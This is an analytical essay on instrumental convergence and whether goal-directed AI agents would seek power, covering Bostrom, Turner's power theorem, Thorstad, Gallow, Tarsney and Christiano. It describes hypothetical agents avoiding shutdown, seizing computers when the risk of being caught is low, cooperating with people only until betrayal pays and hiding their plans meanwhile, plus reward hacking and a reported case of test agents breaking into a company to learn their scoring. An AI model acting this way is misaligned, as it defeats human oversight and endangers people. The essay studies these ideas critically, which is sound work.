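The machine might keep working even after it finishes its proof. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps acquiring resources to check the count, as long as no other action has a higher expected value. Suppose Minsky's machine assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to a mistake in its proof, and each check cuts this probability to a tenth. If checking sacrifices nothing else it values, it never has a reason to stop. But if each check sacrifices a millionth of the value of success, it stops after three, because a fourth would gain only 0.0000009 of that value. A small competing concern can therefore greatly change what such an agent does.

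### Knowledge that serves many goals

The second premise is easier to defend than the first. To acquire computers, an agent has to know who owns them, what they cost and how people will react to its plans. It needs the same knowledge whether it will use the computers to calculate pi or to search for drugs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems could out-persuade elite debaters, so general models already have some of the relevant skills.

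However, an agent can lack this knowledge even if it would be useful for every goal. AlphaProof practised only mathematics, so it could not have taken over a data centre, even if that would have helped it prove theorems. Minsky's machine is dangerous only if it knows a lot about the world outside mathematics. Developers could in principle build a theorem prover without that knowledge, but the most capable mathematical systems of 2026 are general models that have it.

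An agent also has to know something about its final goal to decide which resources to acquire. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, but a microscope is useful for relatively few. Bostrom points out that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision, and the same is true of equipment. An agent that knows little about its goal would therefore probably start with the most general resources, which are also the ones people most want to keep.

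### Why more options suit more goals

Turner and colleagues provide formal support for the first premise. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Suppose one path leads to permanent shutdown, and another leads to a choice between two states where the agent can stay forever. If the agent cares mostly about the long run and we know nothing about its rewards, each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent avoids shutdown in two cases out of three. If the second path leads to 99 such states, it avoids shutdown in 99 cases out of 100.

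They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

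The main theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If one part contains a copy of every possible future in the other, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action leading to that part as favour the other action. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but do not prove it.

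The theorem applies to agents that already act optimally, so it leaves out what they must first learn. If the agent at the fork can't tell which of the two states is better, it picks one at random and gets an average reward of 1/2, no more than it would get from shutdown. It has the usual reason to avoid shutdown if it expects to learn which state it prefers, but no reason if it could never learn this.

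### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power is useful for most goals, agents may not pursue it to a dangerous degree. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

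Gallow similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent may not pursue something useful if getting it takes too much time. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop technology first, because that would delay the delivery.

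Gallow then asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. To illustrate the first, suppose the agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and that it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. It picks the coin toss only about 29% of the time, rather than a third, because the average of two random numbers is rarely very high. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

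Gallow found no general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources. His critics object that he compares individual plans instead of groups of plans. If each of ten plans is equally likely to be the best and eight of them begin with acquiring resources, the agent will probably begin by acquiring resources. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow said the natural thing to object to was how he spread probability over possible desires.

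The theorem about options has the same weakness. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so we could make agents safe by telling them about it. A sensible agent would presumably value Dreamland's states similarly because they are so alike. But then we can't predict the agent's choice by counting the states each option leads to.

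Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this does not make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her. Likewise, training could make some goals far more probable than others. His argument shows that we cannot predict an agent's behaviour just by counting goals, though it does not show that training will produce good goals.

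*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the most careful defence of the first premise. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, such an agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney also proves that if a situation offers more lotteries after we swap the labels of the outcomes, an agent at least tends not to avoid it, though the agent may not prefer it.

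Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. For example, suppose that in one situation an agent can rule out any one of ten outcomes, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8.3% for each of the rest.

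| Agent | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine of the ten outcomes are good | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: only one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

Few outcomes satisfy an agent that wants a proof of one conjecture or a drug for one disease, so it may benefit more from a laboratory for finding the right answer than from protection against a few bad outcomes.

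Tarsney thinks these results become more informative if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Nearly every agent would find that tempting, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to get that power. The results are much less informative in a world with many powerful competitors. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If each friend in a group would defer to any of the others about pizza toppings, each has complete power over the toppings. But agents that want different things and refuse to defer will probably have to compete.

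An agent can also want power without being willing to do anything to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which may seek power without destroying all their rivals, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. The first premise is therefore plausible for an agent with a single goal and a realistic chance of becoming dominant, but much less certain for other agents.

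### When ignorance adds a motive

Tarsney's framework also gives some support to the stronger claim about ignorance. If an agent loses nothing by getting information, it can always ignore the information and act as it would have anyway, so the information never removes an option and may add better ones. In practice, getting information involves some loss, so the agent has to compare what it would gain with what it would risk.

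Suppose an agent has a year to find one item in a list and can check a billion entries a second. It could first seize a thousand times as many computers, but there is a risk, q, that people will notice and shut it down before it finds anything. If it cares only about finding the item, seizing the computers is worthwhile when

q < 1 − P₀ / P₁,

where P₀ is its chance of success with its own computers and P₁ is its chance with the larger number.

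| Entries in the list | Chance with its own computers | Chance with a thousand times as many | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 100% | 100% | None |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.2% | 100% | 97% |
| 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 99.9% |

With the shortest list, the agent will finish in 17 minutes, so more computers would not help it. With the longer lists, it will almost certainly fail if it does nothing, so it has very little to lose. An objective that requires a lot of learning can therefore make a single-minded agent more willing to take risks.

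The result changes if the agent also cares slightly about the harm it does. Suppose it counts seizing the computers as a loss of one ten-billionth of the value of success. With the longest list, it leaves the computers alone, because they would raise its chance of success by only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. With the middle list, it still seizes them, because they would raise that chance by 97 percentage points. If agents care a little about other things, as people do, the most worrying goals may be those that are out of reach now but within reach of an agent with much greater resources. Minsky imagined a machine with such a goal.

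The missing knowledge can also give an agent a reason to harm people directly. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds on them at once. It would have no reason to do this if it already knew the cure, but it can't work out from existing data which compound works.

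Thorstad doubts that a real system would interpret the request so crudely. He gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to reduce suffering. A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real laboratories, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o. But the exchange shows that a model trained on human writing can recognise a limit that nobody has stated. Russell's example is most convincing for a system that has only a score to maximise.

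### Goals that no action can advance

Some goals seem to give an agent no reason to seek anything. If an agent wants to find an item on a list and the item is not there, more computers cannot help. An agent that wants the hash of the whole universe to be zero is in nearly the same position, because as far as it can tell, every action has the same chance of success. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments about generic subgoals require an account of what promoting a goal means. On the simplest probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, and nothing the agent could do would promote the hash goal.

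Tarsney excludes agents that value every outcome equally, because they effectively have no goals. The hash agent does prefer some outcomes to others, but its preference gives it no more guidance than indifference would. Tarsney assumes that an agent picks at random between equally good options. Such an agent would have no reason either to take over a data centre or to leave it alone.

The agent's indifference also depends on its certainty that nothing can help. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that physicists are wrong about what it can measure and that further research could reveal a way to succeed. Since no other action could improve its chances, it has a reason to do the research and to acquire the resources required. The possibility that research might make success less likely need not cancel this reason, because the agent could ignore what it learned.

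A goal with an infinite learning cost is therefore not a reliable safeguard. It might work if the agent also had some other concern, such as not breaking the law, since even a slight concern would outweigh such a small hope. But the safety would then come mostly from that other concern.

### Whether training would produce such agents

An agent with a hopeless goal may be easy to imagine and still be very hard to train. A common method of reinforcement learning changes the probability of an action in proportion to

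score − average score.

If every action scores zero, the scores never differ and the agent never improves. Slow feedback is nearly as bad. If each round of training has to wait three years for drug trial results, 10,000 rounds would take 30,000 years.

Developers therefore train agents mostly on tasks that a computer can score quickly, such as proofs and programs. This is a good reason to expect few agents to get their skills from pursuing goals that are very hard to learn about. But an agent may get its skills from one objective and end up pursuing another.

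Researchers call one version of this goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, and came to collect keys in the process. When it moved to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many. In new environments, it kept chopping as fast as it could until it had destroyed the forest.

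A goal acquired in this way has to fit what happened in training. The first agent could see keys and pick them up, and doing so helped it score. Nothing in its training would have led it to care about the hash of the universe. Goals that arise as side effects of training are therefore more likely to be ones that were easy to pursue in training and become difficult elsewhere. For example, a system that learned to prove theorems might come to care about conjectures that no available method can settle.

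Developers may also replace a difficult goal with an easier one during training. If they can't measure what they want quickly enough, they may reward something that usually goes with it. Thorstad mentions an agent that scored points for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. The training objection doesn't apply to such agents, because their feedback is fast and they can become very good at getting the reward.

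The simplest way to give a capable agent a goal it was not trained on is to state the goal in ordinary words. Tarsney describes language agents that work this way, with a language model planning how to achieve the stated objective. The model's abilities come from its earlier training, so the new objective needs no separate training signal. Someone could ask such an agent to settle a famous conjecture or cure cancer, though it might also apply the limits it learned from human writing to the task.

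METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. The incident illustrates how wanting missing information can lead agents to cross boundaries that people have set. It does not show that the agents wanted lasting power or would have accepted a catastrophe to get what they wanted.

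Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals but doubts that the problem will become catastrophic. The examples of keys and trees come from very simple systems, and he expects the range of mistakes to narrow as models learn from more varied data. That expectation is plausible for mistakes caused by too few training examples, but less convincing when the training reward itself favours the wrong thing, because more of the same training would then make the agent better at pursuing it.

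### Dependence on people

An agent that needs experiments and skilled manual work to achieve its goal also needs people, at least for now. It may have to recruit patients for a trial, and robots can't yet do much of the work of a good technician. If such an agent wiped out humanity, it would lose the help it needed. This objection to the arguments for catastrophic risk is strongest for goals that require a lot of learning, because an agent that already knew everything relevant would need less help.

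Bostrom explains why such cooperation may not last. He imagines an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and cooperates with people because this gets it more digits. When it expects to get more by destroying humanity, its behaviour changes at once. Similarly, suppose an agent is looking for a drug. It will work with people if that gives it a 90% chance of success and turning against them gives it only a 20% chance. If better robots later raise the chance of success from turning against people to 95%, it will do that instead, although its goal has not changed.

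Good behaviour during the first period is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour during the second. An agent that expected its position to improve would also have a reason to hide its plans, since people could still stop it. Dependence would prevent harm permanently only if the agent could never replace the people it needed, or if it never expected to gain from turning against them.

Some goals may meet this condition. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, partly by leaving it fewer others to interact with. An agent that wants to learn what people value would lose its main source of information if it killed them. But it might still control them, since it could get their answers without leaving them free. Russell's imaginary system also harms people it depends on, by giving them tumours.

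An agent that needs human help doesn't have to depend on everyone. A few hundred well-paid technicians might be enough to run its laboratories, and they might not know what the work was for. The agent's dependence gives some protection to the people whose help it needs, but perhaps very little to anyone else.

Delay is still useful because, while an agent depends on human labour, people can refuse to work for it, inspect its experiments and switch off its computers. Bostrom also says that an agent may not find it worthwhile to seek more resources if it has no easy way to acquire them or has equally powerful competitors. Slow experiments could keep an agent in that position for years. The effect on the eventual risk depends on what people do with the time and how quickly automation replaces their labour.

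### Which goals would suffer

Christiano doubts that the costs of learning would make the world safer by falling mainly on harmful goals. In the comments on Arbital, he says that most plausible failures of the orthogonality thesis would be bad news, "perhaps very bad news". If some goals turn out to be incompatible with high competence, he thinks human values are much more likely to be among them than making paperclips.

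One of his examples concerns systems whose only goal is to reproduce and expand their influence. He imagines a powerful agent with many internal processes, some of which might start to work for their own growth. An agent with a complicated goal would have to work constantly to control them, while an agent that only wanted to expand could avoid that effort and let competitive pressure change its character.

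Differences in knowledge could work in the same direction. If goals compete, an agent that wants people's lives to go well starts at a disadvantage to one that wants more computers. It has to learn how people feel, and someone has to decide which theory of a good life it should use, whereas the other agent can count computers.

The size of the handicap matters a great deal. In Christiano's toy model of two racing projects, a 5% loss of productivity hardly changes the odds, but larger handicaps make them much worse.

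| Average productivity compared with the rival | Chance of winning the race |
|---|---|
| 95% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% |

Small handicaps also add up if luck evens out over time. If the race consists of 100 independent periods and the project with the higher average (on a logarithmic scale) wins, the chance of winning for a project at 95% falls to about 30%. Christiano adds that people can easily convince themselves that an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

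He wrote before today's language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text. The extra knowledge that a benevolent agent needs may therefore be easier to acquire than it once seemed, at least for ordinary situations. But he is mainly concerned with whether developers can give a powerful system a benevolent goal and keep it stable, and a system can contain knowledge of human values without having the goal of acting on them.

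A benevolent agent could try to avoid the handicap by gathering resources first and learning about human welfare later, because the argument about generic subgoals applies to good goals as well as bad ones. But it also has to avoid harming people while it gathers the resources. Before building a factory, it has to know what the factory would do to the neighbours' lives, whereas an agent that cares only about paperclips can build wherever is cheapest and needs to know about the neighbours only if they might interfere.
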